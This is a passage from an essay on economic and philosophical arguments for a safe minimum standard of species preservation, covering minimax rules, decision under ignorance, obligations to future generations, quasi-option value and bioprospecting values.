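The TU Delft slides recommend minimax regret for elected decision-makers because they have to answer for their decisions afterwards, when everyone knows which state occurred. This argument describes political incentives well, but it is a weaker reason for letting a species disappear, because the species' value to later generations does not depend on which other projects were proposed.

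Palmini's appeal to Milnor also leads to a conclusion he did not want. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates a theorem of Milnor's about decision rules. If a rule satisfies bonus invariance, is unaffected by added options, ignores the labels on the states, and never selects an option that does worse than another in every state, it must be the rule of equal probabilities. Someone who rejects minimax loss because it violates bonus invariance, and rejects regret because added options affect it, is therefore left with a probabilistic method, which advocates of the safe minimum standard adopted game theory to avoid.

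### Nature as an opponent

Minimax loss suits games between people with opposed interests, such as poker, where a player who leaves an opening should expect an opponent to exploit it. Nature has no such aim, so Bishop and Scott accept that a standard based on minimax may be too defensive. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had argued more generally in 1957 that minimax is too pessimistic for games against nature.

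Pessimism can lead a society to preserve too little as well as too much, though critics usually have only the second in mind. In the insurance game, a hostile opponent would send the disease, so the society should keep the cure. In the lottery game, preserving the species would waste money because the same opponent would make sure it held no cure. Minimax loss is good advice against such an opponent in both games, but no opponent decides what chemicals a fish contains, so a society has no reason to plan as if the cure were bound to be missing.

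Even if nature is indifferent, treating all the possible states as equally likely is a mistake, because the probabilities then depend on how the states are listed. Bishop and Scott show this with their dam and fish. The fish may survive the dam because the water stays warm enough, or because it finds new spawning grounds. An analyst who lists two events, extinction and survival, gives extinction a probability of one-half. Another analyst, describing the same situation, lists extinction and the two ways of surviving as three events, and gives extinction a probability of one-third.

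The way the possible events are worded can change whether the fish is preserved. Suppose the events are treated as equally likely, building the dam causes a $100 million loss in only one of them, through the loss of the fish, and forgoing the dam costs $40 million. If the wording gives two events, the expected loss from building is $50 million, which exceeds the cost of forgoing the dam, so the fish is preserved. If it gives three, the expected loss falls to about $33 million and the dam is built.

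### Choosing by the extremes

Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, a paper first published in 1972, looked for rules that avoid this problem. They assumed that the decision-maker has no information that sets any state apart from the others, and no fixed list of states. As Maskin sets them out, their conditions are that:

- adding or removing other options does not change how two options compare
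- relabelling the states or the options makes no difference
- splitting a state into several states with the same outcomes makes no difference
- if an option is among the best, any available option that does at least as well in every state is also among the best.

Arrow and Hurwicz proved that a rule meeting these conditions can rank options only by their best and worst outcomes.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof using two bets on the fish. One pays $10 if the fish dies out, and the other pays $10 if it survives. Someone who knows nothing about the fish's chances should be indifferent between them, since the bets differ only in the labels on the states. If survival is then split into survival in the old spawning grounds and survival in new ones, the bet on extinction pays in one state out of three and the bet on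 survival pays in two. Splitting a state makes no difference, so the person must still be indifferent. The number of winning states therefore does not matter, as long as there is at least one winning and one losing state.

Middling outcomes become irrelevant to the ranking in the same way. Suppose a bet pays $10, $5 and nothing in the three states. In each state it pays at least as much as a bet that pays $10, nothing and nothing, and no more than one that pays $10, $10 and nothing. Those last two bets rank equally, so the first has the same rank.

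Bishop and Scott regard this as an answer to the charge that minimax is irrationally cautious, because minimax loss is one of the rules that meet the conditions. Woodward and Bishop applied the result to global warming policy in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree* (1997). They argued that when experts hold widely different beliefs, policymakers may face pure uncertainty, and a rational choice then depends on the extremes rather than the midpoint of expert opinion.

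The theorem only partly supports caution, because its conditions also allow choosing the option with the best possible outcome, however bad its worst outcome. They also allow a compromise Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which gives a fixed weight to the best outcome and the remaining weight to the worst.

According to Maskin's account of the theorem, only minimax loss remains once Milnor adds a further condition about mixing bets and two technical ones. Suppose one bet pays $10 only in the second of three states, and another pays $10 only in the third. An even share in both pays $5 in each of those states. If someone considers both bets to be the best available, the mixing condition requires that the even share be among the best too. But a rule that gives any weight to best outcomes ranks the even share lower, because its best outcome is only $5. The condition is attractive because spreading a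 bet seems harmless, and it gives minimax loss a respectable basis as a rule for choosing under pure uncertainty.

However, a rule can be rational without favouring preservation. In the combined game, losses range from zero to $100 million under extinction and from $10 million to $110 million under preservation, so extinction has both the better best outcome and the better worst outcome. Every rule that meets Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions therefore ranks extinction at least as high as preservation, whether its user is an optimist or a pessimist. Preservation does better if the disease comes and the species holds the cure, but under the theorem that advantage does not affect the ranking.

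Someone using Hurwicz's compromise, which weights the best and worst outcomes, would preserve the species in the insurance game if the weight on the best outcome is less than 90 percent, and in the lottery game if it is more than 10 percent. Someone who weights the two outcomes equally would preserve the species in either game alone, but not when both uncertainties are present. The rationality of minimax-like rules supports the safe minimum standard only where preservation improves the best or worst outcome, although Woodward and Bishop took it as clear support for the standard.

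An advocate cannot combine this defence with Palmini's. Adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones, so it fails the first of Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions. The two defences also give opposite answers in the combined game.

### What is wrong with equal probabilities

The dam-and-fish example is also a weaker objection to equal probabilities than it first appears. Gustafsson (2022) proved in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that no rule can ignore the splitting of states and also satisfy four other attractive conditions. The most relevant here is strong dominance, which requires people to prefer an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* reaches much the same conclusion with a slightly different argument.

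Minimax loss avoids the arbitrariness of equal probabilities by giving up strong dominance, which is why it ranked free preservation and no preservation equally in the lottery game. A refinement, lexicographic maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, so it would favor free preservation. But it would not favor preservation at a cost of one cent, because the worst outcomes would no longer be tied. According to Gustafsson, its rankings also depend on how states are split, which brings back the arbitrariness that minimax loss avoids.

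Gustafsson concludes that the objection to equal probabilities is too strong, because it would also rule out every plausible rival. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the proof relies on conditions that other philosophers have disputed. Some think a risk-averse person may violate strong dominance. Others think good manners can justify changing a choice when an option is added, as when a guest takes the smaller of two slices of cake but the middle one of three.

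Neither excuse seems to apply to the species. A polite guest has a reason to care which slices are on the plate, but a conservation agency has no comparable reason to care about rejected projects. Risk aversion is no reason to be indifferent to a free chance of a cure. Equal probabilities and minimax loss therefore both have serious faults, and the dam-and-fish example does not show that minimax loss is the better of the two.

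### Where the argument still works

The minimax loss rule supports preservation when preservation reduces the largest possible loss by more than it costs. This is most likely where extinction itself could cause the disaster. Bishop and Scott mention the many small creatures in the soil that recycle waste and keep the soil fertile. If crops would fail without these creatures and be safe with them, preserving them is insurance. The argument is much weaker for an obscure plant valued mainly because it might yield a drug, since people might preserve the plant and still suffer from the disease they hoped it would treat.

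The minimax case for preservation is still weaker when the species offers a gain rather than protection from a loss. A wild plant might lead to a much better crop than any that farmers now grow. That possibility improves the best outcome of preservation but leaves the worst one unchanged, so it is a reason to save the plant for an optimist but not for someone who follows minimax loss. Many of the benefits conservationists hope for are of this kind.

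Minimax regret covers more of these cases because it accounts for a missed cure or crop. If one accepts that adding options can change its result, it justifies preservation whenever the largest possible benefit is more than twice the cost. Bishop put the cost of preserving the California condor at under $3 million a year, so the rule would justify preserving it if its loss could cost $6 million a year, even if that loss were unlikely.

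That test is easy to pass when preservation is cheap, but when it is expensive, the result depends on how large a benefit the analyst is willing to imagine. Seidl and Tisdell point out that minimax regret still requires approximate costs and benefits, so it does not solve the problem of valuing an uncertain and probably irreversible loss. If a project is worth $1 billion, its opponents must point to a possible benefit from preservation above $2 billion, and its supporters need a reason to dismiss that figure as far-fetched. The regret rule provides no way to decide which possibilities are too remote to count.

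## Arguments from ignorance and from fairness to future generations

Officials who must decide which possibilities are too remote to count usually ask experts, who may disagree. Woodward and Bishop treated such disagreement as pure uncertainty. They warned in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree* that a decision-maker who has no well-defined probabilities may be acting irrationally by making some up.

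Most economists would answer with a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. As Heal and Millner (2017) explain, Savage started from basic axioms of choice, without assuming that any probabilities exist, and proved that people who obey the axioms choose as if they had assigned a probability to every outcome. Anyone whose choices don't fit this description breaks at least one axiom. Heal and Millner (2015) object that this framework gives a probability that officials piece together from conflicting models the same weight as one from a single well-tested model.

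In the middle case between full knowledge and pure uncertainty, experts can say only that a probability lies within a range, such as 40 to 60 percent. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a cautious rule for such cases in 1989. The decision-maker works out the expected result of each option under every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected result is highest.

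This rule can favor preservation in the lottery game, where the disease is certain and minimax loss favored extinction. Suppose preservation still costs $10 million, the disease still causes $100 million in damage, and experts put the chance of a cure between 20 and 50 percent. Even at 20 percent, the expected loss from preservation is $90 million, against a certain $100 million from extinction, so the rule favors preservation. But if one expert put the chance at 5 percent, the expected loss from preservation would rise to $105 million and the rule would favor extinction.

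In the insurance game, where the cure is certain and the disease is not, the rule favors preservation if any expert puts the chance of disease above 10 percent. Disagreement among experts can therefore count for or against a species, and the result depends heavily on who qualifies as an expert.

Disagreement can also justify caution even when decisions are based on expected values. Lewandowsky and coauthors (2014) showed that more uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide means higher expected damage, provided each extra degree does more harm than the one before. If damage grows with the square of warming, 3 degrees of warming for certain causes 9 units of damage, while an even chance of 1 or 5 degrees causes 13 on average. Extinction does not follow this pattern, because colder water cannot harm a fish species that is already extinct.

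### The worst loss one could believe in

In 1991 the economist Charles Perrings proposed a test for remote possibilities that does not use probabilities. As Bishop and Scott describe it, officials first ask whether experience and science can give reliable probabilities for a project's effects. For the effects without reliable probabilities, officials imagine the possible futures and ask how surprised they would be by each. The largest loss they still find believable is called the focus loss. They add it to the expected cost of the better-understood effects and compare the total with the project's benefits.

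Bishop and Scott give the example of a factory that would pollute a river, harming recreational fishing and wiping out an aquatic species that might hold clues to treating cancer. Researchers have taken an interest in North American freshwater clams, for example, because they rarely get cancer. Suppose the expected damage to fishing is $4 million and the largest believable loss from the extinction is a treatment worth $300 million. The total is $304 million, so a factory worth $200 million should not go ahead. If officials could believe only in a treatment worth $50 million, the total would be $54 million and they would approve the factory.

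The test excludes far-fetched losses, but the cutoff is abrupt, since a loss that officials find barely believable still counts in full. Bishop and Scott also object that officials often cannot put a value on the losses they imagine, and that what seems believable changes over time. Perrings recognized that beliefs would change, but his method still relies on what people believe today. Shortly before the discovery of penicillin, few people would have believed that a mold could be so valuable, so its focus loss would have been close to zero.

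### Outcomes nobody has listed

Penicillin is an example of what Bishop and Scott call nescience, in which decision-makers don't know all the possible outcomes or their probabilities, but do know that surprises can happen. Bishop and Scott think this describes real decisions about species better than pure uncertainty does. Even with a suspected cancer cure, nobody can know when researchers would develop it, how common the cancer would be by then or what other treatments would exist.

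Nescience, or not knowing all the possible outcomes, undermines expected-value calculations. The probabilities of the known outcomes should add up to one minus the probability of a surprise, but nobody can estimate the probability of an event nobody has thought of.

Ignorance of the possible outcomes also undermines the alternatives to expected values. Maximin, minimax loss and minimax regret all compare entries in a table, so someone must first list every outcome. If officials list only the outcomes they can name, they do not protect a species whose importance nobody has guessed. If they add an unknown catastrophe, they can put it under either choice, since a dam might prevent an unforeseen famine and a fish might cure an unforeseen disease. Bishop and Scott accept that the worst conceivable outcome should not settle the choice, and say that no one has yet written a theory of decisions under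 nescience.

Defenders of the safe minimum standard appeal to the intuition that people should be cautious about irreversible steps that might have large, surprising consequences. There is a sound reason for this caution. Suppose a dam would wipe out a species of fish. If people preserve the fish and it proves worthless, a later generation can still build the dam, but if they build the dam and the fish turns out to have been valuable, nobody can bring it back. This is enough to favor preservation when the options otherwise look about equal, but it doesn't determine how much a society should pay to keep the choice open.

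### A rule of thumb for limited minds

Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions in organizations, argued in 1957 that real problems are far too complex for the human mind to solve in full. People therefore build a simplified model of their situation and act sensibly within it, often by following rules of thumb. Bishop and Scott, who want a theory of how people should behave rather than a description of how they do, tentatively suggest that the safe minimum standard would be a reasonable rule of thumb. Governments would use markets and benefit-cost analysis for everyday decisions, and would turn to the standard when those decisions threatened a species' survival.

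The economist Tim Brennan added the practical point that a simple rule saves the cost of gathering information and evaluating every case. Michael Toman of the research institute Resources for the Future reports this argument in a 1994 paper, reprinted in the US Environmental Protection Agency's volume of workshop papers, *Integrating the Environment and the Economy* (1995). If a proper study of a species would cost $2 million and preserving it would cost $500,000, it is cheaper to skip the study and preserve the species. If preservation would cost $500 million, the study is a small expense by comparison, and there is little reason to rely on a rule of thumb. This gives Bishop's cost limit a justification that does not depend on game theory.

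People usually come to trust a rule of thumb by seeing how it turns out. Drivers, for example, learn how much distance to leave by seeing accidents. Nobody can observe what an extinct species would have been worth, so the safe minimum standard cannot build up such a record. Bishop and Scott suggest using computer simulations to compare how different rules perform, but a programmer would have to decide which surprises to include.

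### Passing uncertainty on to later people

Unlike the arguments from ignorance, which would apply even to a society whose members lived forever, the argument from fairness depends on there being future generations. In this argument, the standard limits how much uncertainty living people may impose on later people who have no say in the decision.

Bishop and Scott describe a modest way for economists to use this idea, which they call a soft constraint. Analysts assume that a society will fully protect its endangered species, then calculate what people alive now would have to give up. Economists can then tell the public what it would cost to treat later generations fairly by sparing them the uncertainty, but the calculation does not show that the public ought to pay.

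One objection is that later generations will probably be richer than people today, who therefore have no reason to make sacrifices for them. Bishop and Scott reply that economic growth overstates progress, because gross domestic product leaves out environmental damage and counts spending on prisons and pollution clean-up as a gain. They add that nobody knows how long the growth of the past two centuries will continue.

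But even if growth were certain, it would answer the objection only if wealth could replace what was lost. According to Toman, many economists think that investment in knowledge and equipment can make up for most damage to nature, while many ecologists think that nothing can replace natural life-support systems. He adds that local losses are easier to compensate for than global ones, because people can trade or move away.

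Peter Kennedy, an economist at the University of Victoria who has a paper in the same EPA volume, thinks this debate has the wrong focus. He argues that even where a substitute exists, one must still ask whether the living may impose it on later generations without their consent. Anyone who believes later generations should have all the choices available today has to reject every irreversible substitution, including those that would leave later people better off. That duty is much stricter than Bishop's version of the safe minimum standard.

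### The trustee's standard of care

Antony Scott, Bishop's co-author, looked for a less demanding account of the duty in the American law of trusts. A trustee manages property for someone else, and courts expect more caution of trustees than of people managing their own affairs. According to a leading treatise on trusts, the prudence a businessman shows in trade or speculation is not enough. In 1950 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a trustee's primary duty is to preserve the trust's assets and keep its principal safe. Bishop and Scott conclude that if the living hold the earth's resources in trust, they should put conserving them ahead of maximizing growth.

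People may gamble with their own property in ways that would be wrong with someone else's, even at the same odds. The analogy captures this distinction, which benefit-cost analysis misses. It also gives a better reason for caution than the idea of nature as an opponent, because it depends on whose property is at stake and does not require anyone to expect the worst.

The trust analogy supports the safe minimum standard less well in other respects. A trustee can usually sell one asset and buy another, so a duty to protect the value of a trust does not by itself protect each item in it. A generation that replaced a fishery with a university of equal value might have done its duty. The analogy therefore protects a particular species only if nothing could replace it, which returns to the dispute over substitutes. Living people are beneficiaries of the trust as well as trustees, and have needs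 of their own. Trust law does not specify how much they should sacrifice, and unborn people cannot take a complaint to court.

### Whether three ethical theories agree

In 1995 the resource economists Alan Randall and Michael Farmer argued that the three main schools of Western ethics all support a safe minimum standard. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, duty-based theorists by moral principles, and contractarians by what people would agree to. If all three support the standard, a society can adopt it without first settling which theory is right.

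The accounts of these schools in *Different Ways of Thinking about Value*, a chapter of a National Academies report on biodiversity, show how far the agreement goes. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, want to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, and they usually apply this view through benefit-cost analysis. They can support the standard as a safeguard against bad estimates, but they would have no reason to keep it once they were confident that a dam, for example, would do more good than harm.

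Followers of Immanuel Kant, the main duty-based philosopher, ask which principles everyone should follow in a given kind of situation. If there is a duty not to destroy species, a slightly higher profit from a dam does not override it. But a duty to protect a fish species may conflict with a duty to supply a town with water, and Kant said little about such conflicts. The National Academies chapter suggests that a Kantian society would settle them through public deliberation and legislation.

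Some contractarians, following John Rawls, imagine people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. People who did not know which generation they belonged to might well adopt the safe minimum standard, in case they were born after an extinction. They would also want a cost limit, in case they belonged to the generation that had to pay. Contractarians object to any change that harms someone without compensation, so they would insist on paying a farmer who could not use his land because an endangered plant grew there, whereas utilitarians would care mainly about the total cost.

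The three schools agree that a society should need unusually good reasons to cause an irreversible loss, but they disagree about what counts as a good reason, how much people should pay and who should pay. In *Ecological Policies for an Age of Political and Social Fragmentation*, Randall expects people with different ethical views to disagree about what cost is intolerable. He thinks agreement is easier to imagine when people cannot live without the resource, but they can usually live without a little-known fish species.

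Not every ethical theory supports the constraint. The National Academies chapter also describes the libertarian view that a landowner may eat an endangered plant as freely as the vegetables growing beside it, unless society pays for its protection.

Randall and Farmer's conclusion is weaker than the word "support" suggests. They wanted to take biodiversity out of everyday trade-offs, in which giving up 90 cents' worth of it for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain, but they did not want it to override every other aim. They would require a society that wants to relax the standard to first go through a "serious and searching decision process". The three schools can agree to hold such a process while expecting different results from it.

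### Two tiers of decision

Toman and the philosopher Bryan Norton built this kind of process into a general scheme for environmental decisions. Under this scheme, society makes ordinary trade-offs when the effects are small or reversible, and deliberates publicly when they are large and irreversible. Toman's version sorts human impacts by how much harm they do and how hard they are to reverse. He calls the harm a "cost", meaning the cost of damaging nature, not of preserving it.

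| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | Markets and benefit-cost analysis | Later generations can probably absorb the loss |
| **Large harm** | Efficient use, plus general compensation for later generations | The safe minimum standard, set by public rules |

In a 1992 article for Resources for the Future, Toman wrote that society would rule out in advance any impact past a certain level of harm and irreversibility. He named wetlands, Antarctica and the Grand Canyon as candidates for this protection. By 1994 he had softened the scheme, blurring the line between the tiers and allowing society to accept a large irreversible loss if its supporters met a higher burden of proof.

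Toman did not say where the line should go. He expected ecologists to care most about irreversibility and to limit even some low-cost effects if they were permanent. He expected economists to care most about the size of the harm, and some to see no need for a second tier. The scheme helps the two groups see what they disagree about but does not resolve the disagreement.

Kennedy doubts that a democracy should adopt any principle of this kind. He argues that no account of justice between generations is generally accepted, and that people can vote even if they think their generation is entitled to use up the planet. A policy that assumes everyone shares one ethical view may never get through the political process. This objection is stronger against a fixed rule than against the two-tier scheme, in which the public sets the threshold and can change it. Kennedy also accepts that a country could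 write some protection for the future into its constitution, as it does with individual rights.

Toman's scheme requires officials to estimate the harm before they know which tier a decision belongs to, and their ignorance makes that estimate unreliable. If they judge the obscure fish's likely value to be small, its extinction belongs among the losses that later generations can absorb, whereas Bishop's rule would save the fish whenever doing so was cheap. The scheme is also better suited to large ecosystems than to single species.

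The other problem is who deliberates. Farmer (2001), in *Getting the safe minimum standard to work in the real world*, examined the growing use of local stakeholder conventions, special bodies that bypass ordinary institutions to settle unusual environmental disputes. He warned that it is hazardous for such a body to be too detached.

### The charge of inconsistency

Critics ask what justifies switching from cost-benefit analysis to the safe minimum standard near a threshold. Suppose a government builds a road because its benefits exceed its costs by $1 million, after counting the loss of some woodland. The same method shows a net benefit of $20 million from a dam, but the government rejects the dam because it would push a fish species into the critical zone. If money values captured what mattered about the woodland, it is hard to see why they should fail for the fish. If they leave out something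 important, such as the interests of later generations, they presumably left it out when the government approved the road. If losing the fish is worse than losing the woodland, that seems to call for a larger figure in the same calculation rather than a change of method.

Switching from cost-benefit analysis to the safe minimum standard as a population declines can also waste money. Suppose the government refuses to spend $2 million on habitat for a population of 300 fish because analysts value the improvement at $1.5 million. The population falls to 60, and the government then has to spend $40 million on a rescue under the standard. If the analysts had foreseen the rescue, they would have recommended spending the $2 million.

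Legal scholars have similarly debated safety regulations that require companies to reduce a risk as far as feasible. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, quotes Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who argue that such rules fit neither a theory of duties nor, in any straightforward way, a theory of welfare. The same objection can be made against a safe minimum standard with a cost limit, because a strict duty would still apply when it became expensive, and someone concerned only with welfare would weigh all costs, however small.

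Farmer and Randall (1998) address the charge in *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard*. They observe that the standard, as most people then understood it, kept economists' usual aim and changed only the procedure, by paying special attention to uncertainty. That version is consistent, but it amounts to little more than careful benefit-cost analysis. They think there may be grounds for a more fundamental change. Economists rank outcomes with a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's well-being into a single measure. If no such formula covers every choice, a society can use one where it gives an answer and follow the standard where it does not.

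A model that Randall describes suggests where the formula might fail. In an invented version, each generation must catch 20 units of fish to avoid extreme deprivation. If it leaves 100 units in the water, the stock grows to at least 120, so the next generation can catch its 20 and leave 100 again. But if one generation leaves only 50 units, the stock may grow only to 55. The next generation must then either go hungry or leave 35 and make things worse for its successors. People trade some wants against others while stocks are plentiful, but when stocks are low, the basic needs of one generation conflict with those of all later ones. People who agree about roads and woodland may then have no shared way to rank the options.

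This answers the charge of contradiction, because it is consistent to use a second method where the first gives no answer, but it does not prove that the first method leaves such a gap. A utilitarian who believes that one formula covers all generations will see no gap and can accept the standard only as a rule of thumb. Even if there is a gap, other rules could fill it, so Farmer and Randall also rely on support from several moral theories. Those theories all support a constraint but differ on its cost limit.

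The answer is strongest for resources that people cannot live without. For the obscure fish, the argument from ignorance is a simpler defense. Analysts can estimate the value of a road fairly well but the value of the fish very badly, so it is reasonable to trust their figures only for the road. If analysts had good evidence about the fish, however, this argument would no longer justify setting their calculation aside, and the government would need another reason to reject the dam.

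Neither defense resolves the complaint about waste, since a government that waits for the threshold may still spend $40 million to fix a problem that $2 million would have prevented. Randall accepts this and criticizes policies of intervening only when a crisis is visible. He recommends acting early, while the sacrifice for each generation is still modest.

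## The rival method of weighing expected benefits and costs

Most environmental economists would apply benefit-cost analysis to an endangered species, much as they would to a road. They accept that extinction is permanent and its consequences uncertain, but they want to include both facts in the calculation. This also avoids the criticism that they switch methods at a threshold. Bishop and Scott reject this view but state it fairly. Analysts can count any large losses that an extinction might cause among the costs of development, and politicians can deal separately with any unfairness to later generations. The safe minimum standard then seems unnecessary.

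### Values that are easy to miss

John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher developed the leading version of this approach in the 1970s. According to Bishop, they compared the net benefits of developing a natural area with those of preserving it, and warned that analysts usually measure the net benefits of development much better than those of preservation.

Analysts may miss option value, the amount above her expected benefit that a person would pay to be sure of having something she may or may not want later. Suppose someone has an even chance of wanting to visit a river next year, and the visit would then be worth $40 to her, so her expected benefit is $20. If she would pay $23 now to guarantee access, her option value is $3. Option value can also be negative, although economists first assumed that it always favors preservation. If she would want the trip only in a year when she was already doing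 well, paying in advance would leave her with less money in the bad years, so she might offer less than $20. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to benefit-cost analysis, reports that leaving option value out seems to cause no major errors in practice.

Existence value is what people would pay just to know that something exists. Bishop said he would pay something to know that the blue whale would survive, though he didn't expect to see one or use anything made from one. Market prices don't reflect this value, so economists have to ask people about it in surveys.

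The estimated value of a species depends on which question the analyst asks. If developers have the right to destroy the species, the analyst asks how much the public would pay to save it. If the public has a right to the species, the analyst asks how much compensation people would demand for its loss, which is generally more. Economists cannot use theory to determine which question is correct, because that depends on who has the right.

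Krutilla and Fisher also thought that technology would make nature relatively more valuable. Engineers can replace oil with solar power because users get the same electricity, but they have no such substitute for a wild canyon, since people enjoy the canyon itself. An analyst who assumes that the values of nature and development stay constant will therefore overstate the benefits of development.

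### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, identified a further cost of irreversible projects, which is the loss of the chance to decide later with better information. The value of keeping that chance, called quasi-option value, does not depend on anyone's dislike of risk.

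Suppose a dam would wipe out a fish and pay $4 million in each of two periods. The fish is worth nothing in the first period. In the second, it has a 30 percent chance of being worth $20 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. Ignoring discounting, the plans compare as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Plan | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 4 | 4 | 8 |
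| Preserve in both periods | 0 | 20 with probability 0.3 | 6 |
| Preserve now, build later regardless | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Preserve now, decide after learning the truth | 0 | 20 if valuable, 4 if not | 8.8 |

An analyst who considers only plans fixed in advance would build the dam, because its expected value is 8 and that of preserving the fish is 6. But if officials will learn what the fish is worth before the second period, they can wait, then preserve the fish if it is valuable and build the dam if it is worthless. Waiting has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8, so they should wait.

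Learning raises the value of preserving the fish now from $6 million to $8.8 million, so the quasi-option value is $2.8 million. This follows Traeger's definition in *What's the Option?* (2013), which is the value of learning for someone who has already postponed the project. The OECD chapter instead compares waiting with the best fixed plan, which is to build now, so its measure would be $0.8 million. Traeger attributes a measure of this kind to the finance literature. Both measures favor waiting, because the $2.8 million that learning adds is more than the $2 million by which building now beats permanent preservation.

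Waiting is not always better. If the dam paid $5 million a period, building now would be worth $10 million and waiting $9.5 million. The quasi-option value would rise to $3.5 million, but this is still less than the $4 million advantage of building now over permanent preservation.

In the original example, officials who will never learn whether the fish is valuable should save it only if the chance that it is exceeds 40 percent. If they will find out in time, a chance above 25 percent is enough. Quasi-option value therefore gives a precise reason for caution, but officials still need to estimate that chance before they can apply the 25 percent threshold.

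They also need the information to arrive in time. Waiting beats building now only if the chance that officials will learn the truth before the second period is above about 71 percent. This condition is hard to meet for an obscure species, whose use may depend on discoveries a century away. Bishop accepted that quasi-option value matters for the present generation and perhaps the next, but he doubted that anyone could estimate it over longer periods.

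The argument also assumes that people will gain information whether or not development goes ahead. Arrow and Fisher made this assumption, as Fisher and Hanemann noted in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). In *Option Value* (1989), they defended it for wild species, because scientists discover the uses of these species through research rather than by clearing habitat. The assumption would be less reasonable if the main unknown were how much oil lay under a forest, since people might have to drill to find out.

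Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a perennial wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. In their partly hypothetical example, preserving its habitat has a 25 percent chance of producing any benefit from a new crop. The expected future benefits are $763 million from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. Even so, the prospect of learning more adds $328 million to the value of preserving the land for now. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

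There is little evidence from real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

The value of waiting can also count against environmental spending. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents wanted a discount for committing to the work immediately instead of waiting a year to learn more, and the discount came to more than 75 percent of what they would pay on average. A conservation program with large, unrecoverable costs raises the same problem, since delay leaves the money unspent and allows time to learn more.

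The OECD chapter cites Myrick Freeman and colleagues, who describe quasi-option value as the gain from a better way of making decisions. Analysts therefore can't add it to every preservation project as a separate benefit. An analyst who includes the plan to wait and learn among the options has already counted it.

### What one species is worth to drug research

A benefit-cost analysis also requires an estimate of the value of the species itself. Economists have put much effort into estimating one part of that value, the potential of wild species as sources of new drugs. Many of their estimates are low because different species can provide the same drug.

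Suppose each of 250,000 plant species has the same chance of containing a particular drug. Losing one species is likely to do little harm if that chance is high, because several others probably contain the drug, or if it is low, because the lost species probably didn't. Whatever the chance, the probability that a given species is the only source never exceeds about one in 680,000. Even if the drug were worth $450 million, the species would add at most about $660 to the expected value of the search.

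Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, allowed for drugs that are partial substitutes and counted the benefits to patients as well as company profits. Their model gives the approximate formula

value of one more species = (5/12 − R) × P / n

P is the present value of all future drug profits before research costs, n is the number of species, and R is the share of those profits that companies spend on research. Simpson and Craft started from worldwide drug sales of about $300 billion a year, discounted future sales at 3 percent a year, and arrived at about $4 trillion for P. With 10 million species and R at about one-third, the formula gives $33,000.

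This result is sensitive to the share of profits spent on research. Simpson and Craft estimated the present value of research spending at $1.5 trillion, which is 37.5 percent of $4 trillion, but rounded the share to one-third. Without the rounding, the value of a species falls to about $17,000. If research took 5/12 of profits, or about 42 percent, the value would be zero. Simpson and Craft called the exercise highly speculative, and $33,000 is best taken as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

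*Valuing Research Leads* (Rausser and Small, 2000) disputes the assumption, made in a related 1996 paper by Simpson, Roger Sedjo and Walter Reid, that every species is an equally good prospect. Researchers use what they already know to decide which species to test first. Plants in places full of insects often evolve chemical defenses, and relatives of a useful plant may share its properties. The Himalayan yew, for example, became the main source of a cancer drug that researchers first found in the Pacific yew. A promising species is valuable because it saves the cost of testing many poor ones, however many poor ones there are.

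Simpson, Sedjo and Reid estimated that land in western Ecuador was worth about $21 a hectare to drug companies, while Rausser and Small estimated $9,177. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, tested whether using scientific clues to order the search explained the gap. They kept Rausser and Small's other assumptions but made the imaginary researchers search in random order. The value fell only to $8,836, and even when the researchers tested the worst prospects first, it was $8,455.

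Almost all of the difference came from other inputs. Rausser and Small had counted fewer competing species, assumed cheaper tests and more searches each year, and used a different relationship between land area and the number of species. Costello and Ward then gathered ranges for each input from published studies and testing laboratories. For the richest region on their list, their average estimate was $1.23 a hectare, or $14 if researchers could search the best prospects first. Rausser and Small's argument about clues is sound, but it does not show that drug profits alone justify saving habitat.

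### Losing many species at once

The low value of one species is a poor guide to the loss from a great many extinctions. Water is cheap because it is plentiful, but people would pay almost anything for the last of it. Similarly, Costello and Ward's average estimate for the richest land would rise from $1.23 a hectare to $60 if extinctions left only about 150,000 plant species, and to $700 if only 62,500 were left.

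Simpson and Craft estimated that losing a quarter of all species would cost drug research $111 billion. This was about 0.4 percent of one year's world product, or 0.01 percent a year when they spread it over time. Stabilizing greenhouse gas emissions, which might prevent such a loss, would have cost between 0.8 and 2.2 percent of world product according to the estimates they used. They concluded that drug research alone could not justify the expense and stressed that there were other reasons to protect species.

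By their formula, losing nine-tenths of all species would cost drug research about $3 trillion. That is 27 times the cost of losing a quarter, although less than four times as many species would be lost.

Bishop and Scott object to judging such losses by their share of world product. AIDS barely affected the national income of the United States or Europe, yet governments rightly spent heavily on fighting it because those who caught it suffered so much. The objection is a good one because a share of world product doesn't show who suffers or how badly, although it is useful for deciding whether a country can afford a policy.

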